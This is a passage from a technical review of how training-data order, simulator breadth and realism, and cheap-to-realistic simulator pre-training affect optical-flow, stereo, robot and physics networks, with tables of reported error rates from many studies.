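| Training data | FlowNetS on Sintel (2016) | FlowNetS on KITTI 2015 (2016) | Slim FlowNetC on Sintel (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs throughout | 4.21 | 14.28 | 4.15 |
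| Things throughout | 4.50 | 16.10 | 4.93 |
| Equal mixture throughout | 4.10 | 15.57 | 4.25 |
| Chairs, then Things | 3.79 | 14.18 | 4.05 |
| Things, then Chairs | not tested | not tested | 4.60 |

In the 2016 experiment, the Chairs-only network and the staged network both had an error of 4.24 pixels on Sintel at the end of the long stage. Continuing on Chairs reduced the error to 4.21, while switching to Things reduced it to 3.79, so almost none of the gain came from the extra training steps. The staged network's error was 8 percent lower than that of the network trained on the equal mixture, although both trained on the same images. However, the staged network beat the Chairs-only network by less than 1 percent on KITTI's real driving scenes.

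In the 2018 repeat, staged training beat Chairs alone by only 0.10 pixels, against 0.42 in 2016, and the mixture went from slightly better than Chairs alone to slightly worse. The 2016 figures come from one network per row, and neither study gives the spread between repeated runs. Other details of the set-up also seem to matter more than a tenth of a pixel. The slim FlowNetC, trained on Chairs and then Things on the same timetable, had an error of 3.62 pixels on Sintel in *FlowNet 2.0* and 4.05 in the 2018 study. Comparisons within each study are still fair, but the 0.10-pixel gain is weak evidence on its own. The 0.55-pixel difference between the two orders in the repeat is harder to attribute to chance.

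### Why Chairs first might help

Ilg and colleagues conjecture that Chairs helps a network learn matching first. Matching means finding, for each point in the first image, the point in the second image that shows the same thing, and a network needs this skill to estimate flow in any scene. In Chairs there is little else to learn, because the motion is flat and random and the lighting on a chair doesn't change. In Things a network can also reduce its training error by learning how solid objects usually move and how their shading changes as they turn. If it learns these patterns before it can match reliably, it may depend on them in scenes where they don't hold. Training on easy material before hard material is known as curriculum learning.

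The reverse-order result fits this conjecture. After the long stage on Things, switching to Chairs reduced the error more than staying on Things did, so changing the data helped in both directions. But the network that started on Things still had a higher error than one trained only on Chairs. Neither study measured matching separately from the other habits, so the evidence for the mechanism is indirect. The conjecture would also suggest that a network with a built-in comparison layer has less need to learn matching first, and the small gain for the slim FlowNetC is consistent with that. However, the full-size FlowNetC's error fell from 3.58 to 3.04 pixels when its training moved from Chairs to Things, although no control network stayed on Chairs.

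Mayer and colleagues also examined a rival explanation, that Things contains too few small motions. Few of its pixels move less than 5 pixels, whereas the range of motions in Chairs is close to Sintel's. A network trained on Chairs had an error of 4.67 pixels on Sintel, and one trained on Things had an error of 5.76. Mayer and colleagues split each error by the size of the true motion. Motions under 10 pixels accounted for 0.59 of the 1.09-pixel gap, so a shortage of small motions can explain roughly half of it. The Things network was also worse on motions between 10 and 160 pixels, including those above 40, where Things has plenty of examples, and was better only above 160.

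The KITTI results are another reason to doubt this explanation. *FlyingDrones* (Ruzicka, Pflugfelder and Cremers, 2026) reports that the median motion of labelled pixels is 23 pixels in KITTI 2015 and 3.9 in Sintel. If small motions were the whole problem, networks trained on Things should do relatively well on KITTI. But on KITTI in the 2016 experiment, training on Things gave an error 13 percent higher than training on Chairs, compared with 7 percent higher on Sintel. The explanation also does not account for the effect of order, since the mixture and the staged networks trained on the same small motions.

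To handle small motions, Ilg and colleagues made a variant of Chairs with mostly tiny motions, like those in ordinary video, and continued training a stack of three networks on a mixture of this variant and Things. The error on Middlebury's optical-flow scenes fell from 0.44 to 0.38 pixels, but the error on KITTI 2015 rose from 8.94 to 10.07.

The learning rate could explain the order effect more simply, and neither study rules this out. Fine-tuning always ran at lower rates and came after a long first stage, so the first dataset probably had more influence on the final weights. If Chairs is better preparation for Sintel and some Things data adds useful variety, a long stage on Chairs followed by one on Things at a lower learning rate would beat an equal mixture, even if the network does not need to learn matching first. Testing an unequal mixture, with perhaps four Chairs examples for each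 Things example, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### Why the result does not carry over to small calibration sets

The design separates the effect of data order from the effects of data content and the number of training steps. The results also show that a second stage can improve accuracy on datasets used in neither stage. But the second dataset was as large as the first, and it was synthetic, cheap and varied. Training on it therefore carried much less risk of forgetting than fine-tuning on a small calibration set such as KITTI's street scenes.

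Ilg and colleagues also fine-tuned their complete system on a small realistic dataset, the KITTI training scenes. Its error rate on KITTI 2015 was about 30 percent before fine-tuning, measured on the scenes with published labels, and 11.48 percent afterward, measured on the withheld scenes. The same fine-tuning raised its error on Sintel from 2.02 to 3.43 pixels. The order experiment did not show a loss like this because its second training stage was too broad to cause one.

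### The schedule from RAFT to 2026

Teed and Deng (2020) extended the two-stage order to four stages in *RAFT*, and others still copy their sequence. They trained on Chairs, then Things, then a mixture of realistic data, and finally the target dataset. After the first two stages, RAFT had an error of 1.43 pixels on Sintel, against 2.02 for the complete FlowNet 2.0 system. They trained it three times from different random starting weights and reported the median run. Doing the same in the 2018 comparison would have made it easier to judge.

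The mixture combined Sintel frames, from a realistic simulator, with real driving scenes from KITTI and HD1K. Adding the driving scenes reduced RAFT's error even on Sintel, which is an animated film. On Sintel's held-out scenes, the error was 2.08 pixels after fine-tuning on Sintel alone and 1.94 after fine-tuning on the mixture. On the final version of those scenes, it fell from 3.41 to 3.18.

Five years later, *DPFlow* (2025) still followed what it calls the "traditional optical flow training pipeline of five stages". *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow* (Chanda and Kumar, 2026) used the same sequence for a network that uses two large vision models, pre-trained on photographs, with frozen weights. Wang and Deng's own flow network, *WAFT* (2025), adds a stage at the start of the sequence. The table gives the number of training steps in thousands.

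| Network | Before Chairs | Chairs | Things | Mixture | Target dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT (Teed and Deng) | none | 100 | 100 | 100 | KITTI 50 |
| *DPFlow* | none | 100 | 1,000 | 120 | KITTI 2 or Spring 120 |
| *WAFT* | TartanAir 300 | 50 | 200 | 200 (for Sintel) | KITTI 5 or Spring 200 |
| Chanda and Kumar | none | 200 | 360 | 320 | KITTI 200 or Spring 400 |

Step counts are only roughly comparable, because *WAFT* processes 32 image pairs per step and Chanda and Kumar's network processes 4 or 8. Even so, the recipes differ far less in the order of their stages than in the length of each one. Training on KITTI, which has a few hundred scenes, ranges from 2,000 to 200,000 steps.

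In the three later recipes, the mixture also contains Things, which makes the third stage a form of joint training and should limit forgetting. *Improving Optical Flow on a Pyramid Level* (2019) measured such forgetting in an earlier network. Fine-tuning it on Sintel alone reduced its error on Sintel from 1.77 to 1.19 pixels but raised its error on Things from 5.77 to 11.80. For KITTI, the same work countered forgetting with distillation, in which the pre-trained network labels the training images before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning then combines the measured labels, with a weight of 0.9, and the pre-trained network's predictions, with a weight of 0.1.

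Developers probably keep using the schedule partly because it makes results comparable. Reijalt and colleagues tested every network with its weights from after the Chairs and Things stages because nearly all developers release those weights. *Rethinking Dense Optical Flow without Test-Time Scaling* and other recent work use the same two datasets for zero-shot tests. In *Learning Optical Flow with Task-Oriented Feature Adaptation* (2026), each new variant follows the same Chairs and Things schedule as the network it modifies. A developer who changes both the network and the data can't tell which change improved the result. Chanda and Kumar mention this problem when comparing their network with two competing networks that had extra training on TartanAir.

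### Attempts to replace Chairs

TartanAir is a synthetic dataset with varied camera paths through many environments. Following the earlier network SEA-RAFT, *WAFT* trains for 300,000 steps on TartanAir before a short stage on Chairs, so training no longer starts with Chairs or runs from simple to complex. If the conjecture about matching is right, this order should have been a handicap, unless other parts of the recipe make up for it. One candidate is its image encoder, a frozen network pre-trained for depth estimation, which supplies useful features before any training on flow. For its zero-shot tests, *WAFT* returns to training on Chairs and then Things, with 50,000 steps on each.

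*Flow-Anything* (2025) replaces the cheap simulator's images instead of reordering them. It takes single real photographs, generates a new view of each scene, and computes the optical flow between the two images. The resulting dataset is large and has realistic textures, but the second image in each pair is generated.

Published networks alone can't establish the value of the Chairs stage, because almost all networks trained with labels include it. Released weights do show what each later stage adds. Ruzicka and colleagues ran 88 sets of weights from 16 families of networks on a new synthetic test set of small drones in flight, rendered with physically based lighting, and measured the error on drone pixels. At a resolution of 960 by 432, RAFT's error was 2.15 pixels after Chairs, 1.81 after Things, 1.71 after the mixture with Sintel and 2.35 after KITTI. The errors of GMFlow, which matches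 points across the whole image, were 2.19, 1.70, 1.67 and 2.69. For both networks, the final stage on real driving scenes left the error higher than it had been after Chairs. At full resolution, the Things stage made some networks worse, and VCN's error rose from 3.8 pixels to more than 13.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of order, because each later stage also adds training steps and new data. They do suggest that the training schedule matters about as much as the network's design. At 960 by 432, the weakest family's lowest error was 1.8 times the strongest family's, while errors within a single family, VideoFlow, differed by a factor of 3 depending on the weights.

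Ruzicka and colleagues also tried a small second dataset, which the order experiments had not done. They fine-tuned four networks on 800 drone image pairs and tested them on 100 held-out pairs. The error fell by 19 to 37 percent for three of the networks and rose by 4 percent for RAFT. On real footage from 21 cameras, all four networks, including RAFT, located drones better than before fine-tuning.

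## Experiments on the breadth and realism of the cheap simulator

The Chairs and Things datasets differ in their shapes, motions, lighting and much else, so comparing them cannot show which property makes one better for pre-training. Several groups have since generated many small datasets that differ in one property at a time, trained a new network on each, and compared the networks' errors on scenes from other sources. Almost all of these tests are zero-shot, so they measure only the effect of pre-training.

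### Simple moving shapes

Mayer and colleagues started from the recipe for Chairs, varied the shapes, textures, motions and lighting, and trained the slim FlowNetC from scratch on each variant. The table gives the errors on the clean version of Sintel.

| Property | Training data | Endpoint error on Sintel (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes and motion | Rectangles that only slide | 5.29 |
| | Polygons and ellipses that only slide | 4.86 |
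| | The same, also rotating | 4.79 |
| | The same, also growing and shrinking | 4.52 |
| | The same, with holes and thin parts | 4.60 |
| | The same, also bending | 4.50 |
| Texture | Patches of flat colour | 5.85 |
| | Cloud-like colour noise | 5.08 |
| | Photographs | 4.57 |
| Size of motions | Similar to Sintel | 4.60 |
| | Doubled | 4.99 |
| | Tripled | 5.75 |
| Lighting | No shading | 4.41 |
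| | Fixed shading on each object | 4.16 |
| | Moving shadows and highlights | 4.22 |

Training on sliding rectangles gave a lower error than training the same network on Things (5.76 pixels). The richest set of shapes gave a slightly lower error than Chairs (4.50 pixels against 4.67). About a third of the gain from richer shapes and motions came from letting the shapes grow and shrink. That change also cut the error on KITTI 2015 from 18.1 to 15.5 pixels, presumably because everything ahead of a moving car grows in the image. The smallest differences in the table could be due to chance, since Mayer and colleagues report only one result for each variant.

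Photographs worked best as textures, and the network trained on them also did well on other textures. On test images with flat-colour patches, its error was 3.88 pixels, close to the 3.57 of the network trained on such patches. On cloud-like images, its error was 4.13 pixels, compared with 6.10 for the flat-colour network. Matching Sintel's motion sizes also helped. Shading gave a modest gain, perhaps because it adds detail to plain surfaces that the network can match, but realistic moving shadows gave no further gain.

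Mayer and colleagues also built a dataset called Driving, in which a virtual car moves through streets made of blocks and cylinders. The scenes have no pedestrians or road signs, but the camera spacing, focal length and lighting imitate KITTI's. Of the five synthetic datasets they compared, training on Driving gave the lowest error on KITTI's real scenes, 11.1 pixels against 16.2 for the next best. It also gave the highest error on Sintel, 10.95 pixels against 5.73 for Chairs. This comparison used fewer Sintel frames than the table, so its errors are higher. Imitating KITTI's camera and motion therefore helped a lot on KITTI, even though the scenes were crude.

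Altering existing images during training can also add breadth. Random changes to colour, position, rotation and scale reduced the error on Sintel from 7.66 to 4.60 pixels, a larger improvement than came from increasing the amount of data a hundredfold. In a separate stereo experiment, imitating the colour fringes that a real camera's sensor produces reduced the error on KITTI by 5 percent.

They summed up their results as "Realism is overrated", meaning mainly that effects such as sophisticated lighting help little. Their best results still depended on realistic motion sizes and textures taken from real photographs. They also warned that the conclusion may not hold for tasks such as object recognition.

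### Floating objects in furnished rooms

Current stereo networks train on rendered 3D scenes, so a developer must also decide how to arrange the objects. In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?*, Yan, Raistrick and Deng (2025) studied this decision with a program that builds and furnishes rooms by rule and can scatter objects in mid-air. For each setting, they generated 5,000 image pairs and trained RAFT-Stereo, a stereo version of RAFT, from random weights for 75,000 steps. They then measured its error on real benchmarks without fine-tuning.

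The reference setting has furnished rooms, 10 to 30 floating objects of all types, and cameras between 4 and 40 centimetres apart. Each of the other rows in the table changes one aspect of this setting. The figures are pixel error rates in percent, with Middlebury at half resolution.

| Training data | Middlebury | ETH3D | KITTI 2015 | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference setting | 6.60 | 3.92 | 5.11 | 10.60 |
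| Up to 10 floating objects | 7.78 | 3.62 | 6.09 | 12.21 |
| No floating objects | 12.52 | 4.47 | 6.19 | 16.40 |
| No furniture | 8.35 | 4.39 | 6.28 | 12.72 |
| Only chairs floating | 5.29 | 3.64 | 7.02 | 11.22 |
| Only bushes floating | 6.04 | 3.13 | 5.42 | 12.19 |
| One matt material | 7.21 | 2.77 | 5.41 | 12.73 |
| Only metal and glass | 8.37 | 4.95 | 4.97 | 9.80 |
| Cameras 4 to 10 cm apart | 9.60 | 2.89 | 6.64 | 17.03 |
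| Cameras 20 to 30 cm apart | 7.01 | 14.05 | 5.37 | 8.96 |

Training on ordinary furnished rooms gave poor results even on Middlebury's indoor scenes. Adding a few floating objects cut the error from 12.52 to 7.78 percent, and adding many cut it to 6.60 percent. Yan and colleagues suggest that the geometry of fully realistic rooms varies too little for a network to learn efficiently from a limited number of images.

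Removing the furniture but keeping the floating objects also raised the error on every benchmark. On KITTI 2015, which shows streets, the error rose from 5.11 to 6.28 percent, so the benefit of furniture cannot come only from familiarity with rooms. A more likely reason is that furniture stands on floors and against walls, an arrangement that is common in real scenes of all kinds but that random placement rarely produces.

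Narrower data sometimes improved results on one benchmark but worsened them on another. Using only chairs as the floating objects lowered the Middlebury error to 5.29 percent but raised the KITTI 2015 error to 7.02 percent. Using only metal and glass helped on Booster's shiny and transparent objects but hurt on Middlebury and ETH3D. Yan and colleagues kept all object types because that setting was the most reliable across benchmarks.

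Camera spacing had the largest effect, because disparity grows in proportion to it. Cameras a few centimetres apart produce small disparities, so a network trained only on such images gets few examples of large ones. Training with spacings of 20 to 30 centimetres more than tripled the error on ETH3D, whose cameras are about 6 centimetres apart. At full resolution, where disparities in pixels are twice as large, training with the small spacings raised the Middlebury error from 9.19 to 32.47 percent. Random changes to the lighting made little difference on any benchmark.

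Training on a mixture of scene types worked better overall than training on any single type. Training on furnished rooms alone gave an error of 6.60 percent on Middlebury, compared with 9.90 percent for dense floating objects without a room and 12.27 percent for natural landscapes. An equal mixture of the three, with the same total of 5,000 pairs, gave an error of 6.04 percent on Middlebury and 2.51 percent on ETH3D. On KITTI 2015, the mixture matched furnished rooms alone.

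Yan and colleagues also measured how much computing time realism takes. The program's full procedure for arranging furniture took 51 minutes per room, and a rougher version took 13. With 5,000 pairs each, the full procedure gave a lower error on Middlebury (6.15 percent against 6.60) and a higher one on KITTI 2015 (6.29 against 5.11). With equal computing, the researchers could produce 30,000 pairs using the rougher arrangement and faster rendering, which gave errors of 5.63 percent on Middlebury and 5.45 on KITTI 2015. The KITTI 2015 error was slightly higher than with 5,000 roughly arranged pairs, despite six times as much data, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point in these experiments may be chance.

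They had also chosen their settings by the scores on these benchmarks, which could inflate the scores. As a check, they generated a final dataset of about 163,000 pairs, trained another stereo network on it, and tested the network on real driving scenes they had not used to choose the settings. Its error was 1.89 percent, compared with 2.74 percent for the same network trained on about 600,000 pairs from four older synthetic datasets.

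### Shapes that resemble nothing in particular

The rooms in Yan and colleagues' generator still contain recognisable furniture, but *SimpleProc* (Ma, Raistrick and Deng, 2026) uses no recognisable objects. Its program draws a random closed curve, sweeps it along another random curve to make a solid, roughens the surface and covers it with brick, wave or noise patterns. It then arranges these solids around a central object, sometimes inside a plain box that stands for a room.

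Ma and colleagues used these images to train a network for multi-view stereo, which estimates depth from several photographs of a static scene taken from known positions. They also trained the same network on eight curated datasets built from game environments, artists' scenes and scans of real objects. The score is the percentage of pixels whose estimated depth is close to the true one, averaged over five real benchmarks. With 8,000 images of each kind, the network scored 77.1 percent when trained on the rule-made shapes and 73.2 percent when trained on the curated data. They trained each network three times, and the scores varied by only about 0.2 points.

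With much more data the advantage disappeared. The network scored 80.0 percent when trained on 352,000 rule-made images, while an existing version trained on 692,000 curated images scored 81.8. Without ScanNet, a benchmark of real rooms, the network trained on rule-made images was slightly ahead, at 86.6 percent to 86.3. Ma and colleagues point out that ScanNet's depth measurements are noisy and that many of its neighbouring views don't show the same surfaces. Where there is nothing to match, a network has to rely on what rooms usually look like, which it can't learn from abstract shapes.

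They also changed individual rules. Using cubes, spheres and cylinders gave a score of 71.8 percent, and using the swept shapes gave 76.8. Adding the room box raised the score from 74.1 to 75.5, a smaller version of the furniture result. Choosing a random field of view for each camera gave 75.9, compared with 74.1 for the best fixed one. However, spreading the cameras over a wider range of angles than the default cut the score to 73.1, so more breadth does not always help.

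These images save artists' labour rather than computing time, since unrealistic images can still be slow to render. Each took 262 seconds on a graphics card, whereas Yan and colleagues rendered more realistic images in about 27 seconds each, though possibly on different hardware.

### When the simulator makes the task too easy

Some unrealistic features are harmful because they let a network learn a shortcut, a method that solves the training task but fails on real images. Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Domain Robustness in Stereo Matching Networks by Removing Shortcut Learning*, found one in stereo data. A point often has almost exactly the same colour in both images of a rendered pair, whereas its colours can differ in a real pair because the two cameras differ slightly and shiny surfaces look different from each camera's position. A network trained on rendered pairs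 can therefore match points by looking for identical colours, and it loses accuracy when the colours differ.

To fix this, Chuah and colleagues changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the left and right images separately during training. They also added noise and colour changes to a few random patches in one of the two images. This second step addressed another shortcut, in which the network relies on the overly simple textures of synthetic objects, such as cars without reflections.

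They trained two networks on synthetic data alone and tested them on KITTI 2015's real scenes. The error of PSMNet, a popular stereo network at the time, fell from 28.0 to 4.5 percent with the colour changes and to 4.0 percent with both steps. GwcNet's error fell from 11.3 to 3.8 percent. Part of an apparent sim-to-real gap can thus be a flaw in how the simulator produces pairs. Yet the repaired images were less realistic than the originals, since one view could be several times brighter than the other.

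### Which settings to randomise

In experiments on domain randomisation, varying geometry helped more than varying appearance. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StereoCarla*, rendered stereo images in a driving simulator with cameras from 10 centimetres to 3 metres apart. Training on all spacings gave an average error of 5.3 percent over four real benchmarks, compared with 6.6 percent for the best single spacing and 75 percent for the 10-centimetre spacing alone. Mixing camera angles also helped, as the best single angle gave an error of 6.1 percent. Adding fog, rain, night and other weather reduced the average error only from 5.45 to 5.32 percent. The full dataset is larger than each subset, so not all of these gains come from variety.

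Acuna, Philion and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation*, found a similar pattern for a different task. They trained networks in a driving simulator to mark vehicles on an overhead map and tested them on real recordings. The number of vehicles in a scene and the number of vehicle models affected accuracy, but variety in paint colours mattered little. Training only on sunny scenes with well-chosen vehicle positions gave better results than training on any mixture of weather with vehicles placed along the simulator's roads. However, they also trained on unlabelled real images, which they found could make up for much of the missing variety in weather and vehicle models. Without those images, appearance might have mattered more.

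The largest test on real machines is in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models that take a camera image and a written instruction and output the movements of two robot arms. Each model learned from 100 simulated demonstrations per task, with no real data in this training stage. The researchers randomised one setting at a time and ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots. The table gives the real-robot success rate, averaged over the five tasks.

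| Randomised in simulation | Average success on real robots |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distracting objects | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

These models control a robot, so the results do not carry over directly to perception. The right movement depends on the height of the table but not on the colour of the wall. A model that has seen only one table height can learn to reach to that height without estimating it from the image, much as a stereo network can learn to compare colours. Varying appearance still helped. Randomising the lighting and distracting objects, on top of table height, camera position and background, raised success on all five tasks. Changing the background at every moment of a demonstration also worked better than changing it once.

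Jin and colleagues tested realism separately, with three levels of rendering quality. Success on the real robots rose with quality, but only slightly from medium to high. The medium level already included ray tracing, which computes the paths of light through the scene. More realistic physics also helped, but less than better images did.

### Reconciling breadth and realism

Mayer and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with the value of furniture in Yan and colleagues' experiments because the two findings concern different kinds of realism. Mayer and colleagues found little benefit from realistic lighting on chairs. Yan and colleagues also found little effect from realistic lighting, but they did find a benefit from a realistic arrangement of objects.

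Realism seems to help when it adds variation that the test scenes contain and the training data lack. Furniture standing on floors adds variation that floating objects do not provide, floating objects add depths and outlines that are rare in furnished rooms, and photographs add fine detail that artificial textures lack. This fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that an input that varies strongly in the target must also vary in the source, even if the source looks quite different. It also explains why realism hurt when it narrowed the data, as in the furnished rooms with nothing in mid-air.

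Variation that real scenes lack can also help when it removes a false regularity in the simulated data, such as identical colours in both views. But Ma and colleagues' result for camera angles shows that randomising beyond the useful range can reduce accuracy. In Mayer and colleagues' experiments, training on larger motions than Sintel's also raised the error on Sintel. It hardly helped on test images with equally large motions, probably because the slim network could not handle motions that large.

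Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, looked for a way to predict how useful a synthetic dataset would be without training on it. They collected published results for 21 synthetic datasets or dataset versions, on tasks such as object detection and labelling image regions. They measured how similar the synthetic images were to real ones in appearance and geometry. When a real image had no direct synthetic counterpart, they compared it with the most similar of ten random synthetic images, so the score depends partly on how well the synthetic data cover the real images.

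The best measure of appearance had a linear correlation of 0.59 with accuracy on real data, and the best measure of geometry had one of 0.55. A formula that combined one measure of each kind reached 0.83. The best single measure depended on which datasets were compared. Appearance tended to matter more when the main difference was lighting or texture, and geometry when it was viewpoint or placement.

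The correlation of 0.83 is too optimistic, because Bartkowiak and colleagues fitted the formula to the same 21 results they tested it on. When they fitted it to ten results and tested it on the others, the typical correlation was 0.76. When the two groups came from different families of datasets, 19 percent of the tests gave a negative correlation, meaning the formula tended to rank better datasets lower. A developer could use such scores to discard poor candidate datasets, but would still need to train and test on the rest.

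More synthetic data of a familiar kind may add little. Reijalt and colleagues compared published optical-flow networks and found that synthetic data beyond Chairs and Things, including TartanAir's more than one million frame pairs, did not reliably improve accuracy on real image pairs. The most accurate networks had trained on Chairs and Things alone, or with a small amount of more realistic data. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the networks also differ in design. In stereo matching, a large and varied synthetic pool can produce an accurate model without fine-tuning. Wang and Deng's model, trained only on synthetic data, ranked first on two of ETH3D's error measures.

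### What zero-shot tests leave open

The dataset that gives the lowest zero-shot error may not be the best one to fine-tune from. Fine-tuning can correct some faults with a few hundred examples, so pre-training data that avoid those faults lose much of their advantage. For example, a network fine-tuned on a calibration set from KITTI can learn KITTI's camera, road layout and typical motions. Driving's lead over Chairs on KITTI would therefore probably shrink, but the variety in Chairs might still help with scenes that KITTI lacks. These experiments do not test this prediction, because Mayer and colleagues did not compare the two networks after fine-tuning on KITTI.

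Guo and colleagues' main experiment included a second stage, but it varied the second dataset instead of the first. They pre-trained a stereo network on SceneFlow, a synthetic collection that includes Things and Driving, then trained it further on one of ten other datasets. Further training on Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic imitation of KITTI's streets, cut the error on KITTI 2015 from 7.5 to 4.0 percent but raised the error on ETH3D from 23 to 74 percent. StereoCarla also shows only driving scenes, but it has a wide range of camera spacings and angles, and training on it reduced the error to 3.2 percent on ETH3D and 4.9 percent on KITTI 2015. Breadth in the second dataset therefore made a large difference, though StereoCarla has up to several hundred thousand images, far more than a normal calibration set.

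Chuah and colleagues compared a network fine-tuned on KITTI's real scenes with one trained only on synthetic data with their colour and patch changes. On a different set of real driving images, the fine-tuned network did better under cloud and in sunshine, where its error was 3.4 percent against 3.8. In rain it did much worse, with an error of 12.3 percent against 8.5. KITTI contains no rain, so the pre-training data and the way the researchers altered it may matter most in conditions that the fine-tuning set leaves out. However, the fine-tuned network was trained without the colour and patch changes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in rain came from fine-tuning.

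Acuna and colleagues came closer to a direct test by adding 2, 5 or 25 percent of the real labels to the training data. Their approach still beat the alternatives at all three levels, but it combined better vehicle placement with a different training method, so the gain may not come from the simulated data. A cleaner experiment would be to pre-train a separate network on each of Yan and colleagues' variants, fine-tune all the networks on the same few hundred real pairs, and test them on scenes both like and unlike those pairs.

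## Studies that go from a cheap simulator to a realistic one

Studies that move from one simulator to another are the cleanest test of the method. The labels in the fine-tuning set are exact, and researchers can make the set any size. They can also train another model on a very large realistic dataset to see how much accuracy the two-stage method loses by comparison, and run the same scene through both simulators to measure how much the results differ. None of this is possible with KITTI's few hundred labelled street scenes. However, these studies leave out the last step, from the realistic simulator to a real sensor.

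Most of these studies come from physics and engineering, not perception, and their networks predict such things as the energy of a molecule or the air pressure on a car. Comparable tests of driving or robot vision are scarce. The nearest is probably an experiment by Ruzicka and colleagues, who fine-tuned flow networks on 800 rendered pairs of drone images. The training procedure carries over to perception, because physicists use similar kinds of network and face the same choices about the learning rate, which weights to freeze and how much data of each kind to make. The size of the savings is not a reliable guide for perception, because it depends on the task and on how much the two simulators differ. The test examples usually come from the same range of conditions as the calibration set, so most of these studies provide little evidence about unseen scenarios.

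### Image networks in cosmology

The study closest to perception is *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology* (Saoulis, Piras and colleagues, 2025), which trains convolutional networks, a standard design for images, to read maps of dark matter. Each map is a 256-by-256-pixel image of a slice through a simulated universe. From one map, the network estimates properties of that universe, such as how much matter it contains and how unevenly the matter is spread, and gives a probability for every possible value. The cheap simulator computes only gravity, while the realistic one also computes the behaviour of gas, stars and black holes, which changes how the dark matter clusters.

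Saoulis and colleagues pre-trained a network on more than ten thousand maps that took little compute to simulate, then fine-tuned it on realistic sets of different sizes, with six runs for each size. After fine-tuning on 200 realistic maps, the network gave the true values a higher probability than a network trained from scratch on 6,400, but it was still overconfident. Its confidence became reliable at about 800 maps, compared with 6,400 for training from scratch, so they estimate that pre-training cut the number of realistic maps needed by a factor of eight. In a harder version with five unknown properties instead of two, the reduction was a factor of 10 to 15.

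Without fine-tuning, the pre-trained networks did extremely poorly on realistic maps, but a further experiment showed that their features were good. One part of the network condenses the map into 128 numbers, the features, and another turns them into probabilities. Saoulis and colleagues took a network fine-tuned on 200 maps, froze the first part, and retrained the second on all the realistic maps. The result improved, so with very few realistic examples the weakness was in turning features into probabilities. Pre-training can therefore be useful even when the zero-shot score is bad.

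The two simulators had produced matching pairs of maps from the same initial conditions. To test whether the method depended on these pairs, the researchers pre-trained on one group of universes and fine-tuned on another, which made no noticeable difference. A developer can therefore pre-train on existing data from a cheap simulator without recreating its scenes in the realistic one.

Saoulis and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the pre-training rate. This worked well with small calibration sets, but fine-tuning on the entire realistic dataset gave slightly worse results than training from scratch on the same maps. Raising the learning rate removed this difference. The linear theory has the same trade-off, so a rate that suits 200 examples may be too low for 10,000.

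Pre-training did not improve estimates of one of the five properties, the share of ordinary matter, which has little effect in a simulator that computes only gravity. This fits the condition in Wu and colleagues' theorem that the important inputs must also vary in the source. But it is weak evidence, because even the network trained on all the realistic maps could barely estimate that property.

### Particle jets

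A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a collision in an accelerator such as the Large Hadron Collider. Jet classifiers take the particles as a cloud of points, much like networks that recognise objects in laser scans, and predict what kind of particle started the jet. Physicists simulate the detector in two ways. Fast simulation, often with a program called Delphes, uses simple formulas for how precisely the detector measures each particle. Full simulation, with a program called Geant4, follows the particles through the detector's material and takes far more computing.

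Schott and Flek (2026), in *Transfer Learning Across Fast- and Full-Simulation Domains in High-Energy Physics*, pre-trained networks on fast simulation for three tasks, including distinguishing jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons. They then fine-tuned the networks on either full simulation or a fast simulation of a different detector. The pre-trained networks typically needed about half as much target data as networks trained from scratch. The step to full simulation was large because the two datasets also used different models of the collision itself, and the fully simulated collisions produced more jets with higher energies. The fast-simulation dataset had only 100,000 to 200,000 collisions of each type, about as many as the full-simulation dataset. A developer would normally have far more fast-simulation data, so the saving in target data might be larger in practice.

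*Solving Key Challenges in Collider Physics with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a much larger case. Its network, OmniLearn, was pre-trained on 100 million jets from fast simulation, then fine-tuned on jets from a full simulation of the ATLAS detector. It classified 89.4 percent of jets correctly after fine-tuning on 4 million jets, and only half a percentage point more, 89.9 percent, after fine-tuning on 40 million. However, even 4 million examples would be an enormous fine-tuning set in vision.

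In *OmniX* (2026), with only 1,000 labelled jets, a network trained from scratch barely separated jets started by top quarks from ordinary ones, while fine-tuned networks improved on their own zero-shot results. The step from pre-training to target data was smaller here because both came from the Delphes simulator, with different detector settings, as described in *OmniLearned* (2025).

### Pre-training error and fine-tuned error

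A network's accuracy on the pre-training data can predict its accuracy after fine-tuning. The best evidence comes from force fields, networks that take the positions of the atoms in a molecule and predict its energy and the forces on each atom. Gardner, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields*, used about 500,000 arrangements of small organic molecules. For each one they had an accurate energy from a quantum-chemical calculation that takes a great deal of computation, and an approximate energy and forces from density functional theory, which takes less. They assumed that an approximate label takes a tenth as much computation as an accurate one.

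Both stages take the same kind of molecule as input, and only the labels differ, as in the case Li and Zou analysed. In perception, the difference is usually in the inputs.

The table shows how much pre-training reduced the error in predicting accurate energies, compared with training only on the accurate labels. The test molecules had chemical formulas that did not appear in pre-training or fine-tuning.

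| Accurate labels for fine-tuning | Reduction with 10,000 cheap labels | Reduction with 174,000 cheap labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 70% |

Pre-training helped most when accurate labels were few, but it still halved the error when there were 100,000 of them. A network trained on 45,000 cheap and 1,000 accurate labels had a lower error than one trained on 10,000 cheap and 100,000 accurate labels, and its labels cost about one eighteenth as much at the assumed prices.

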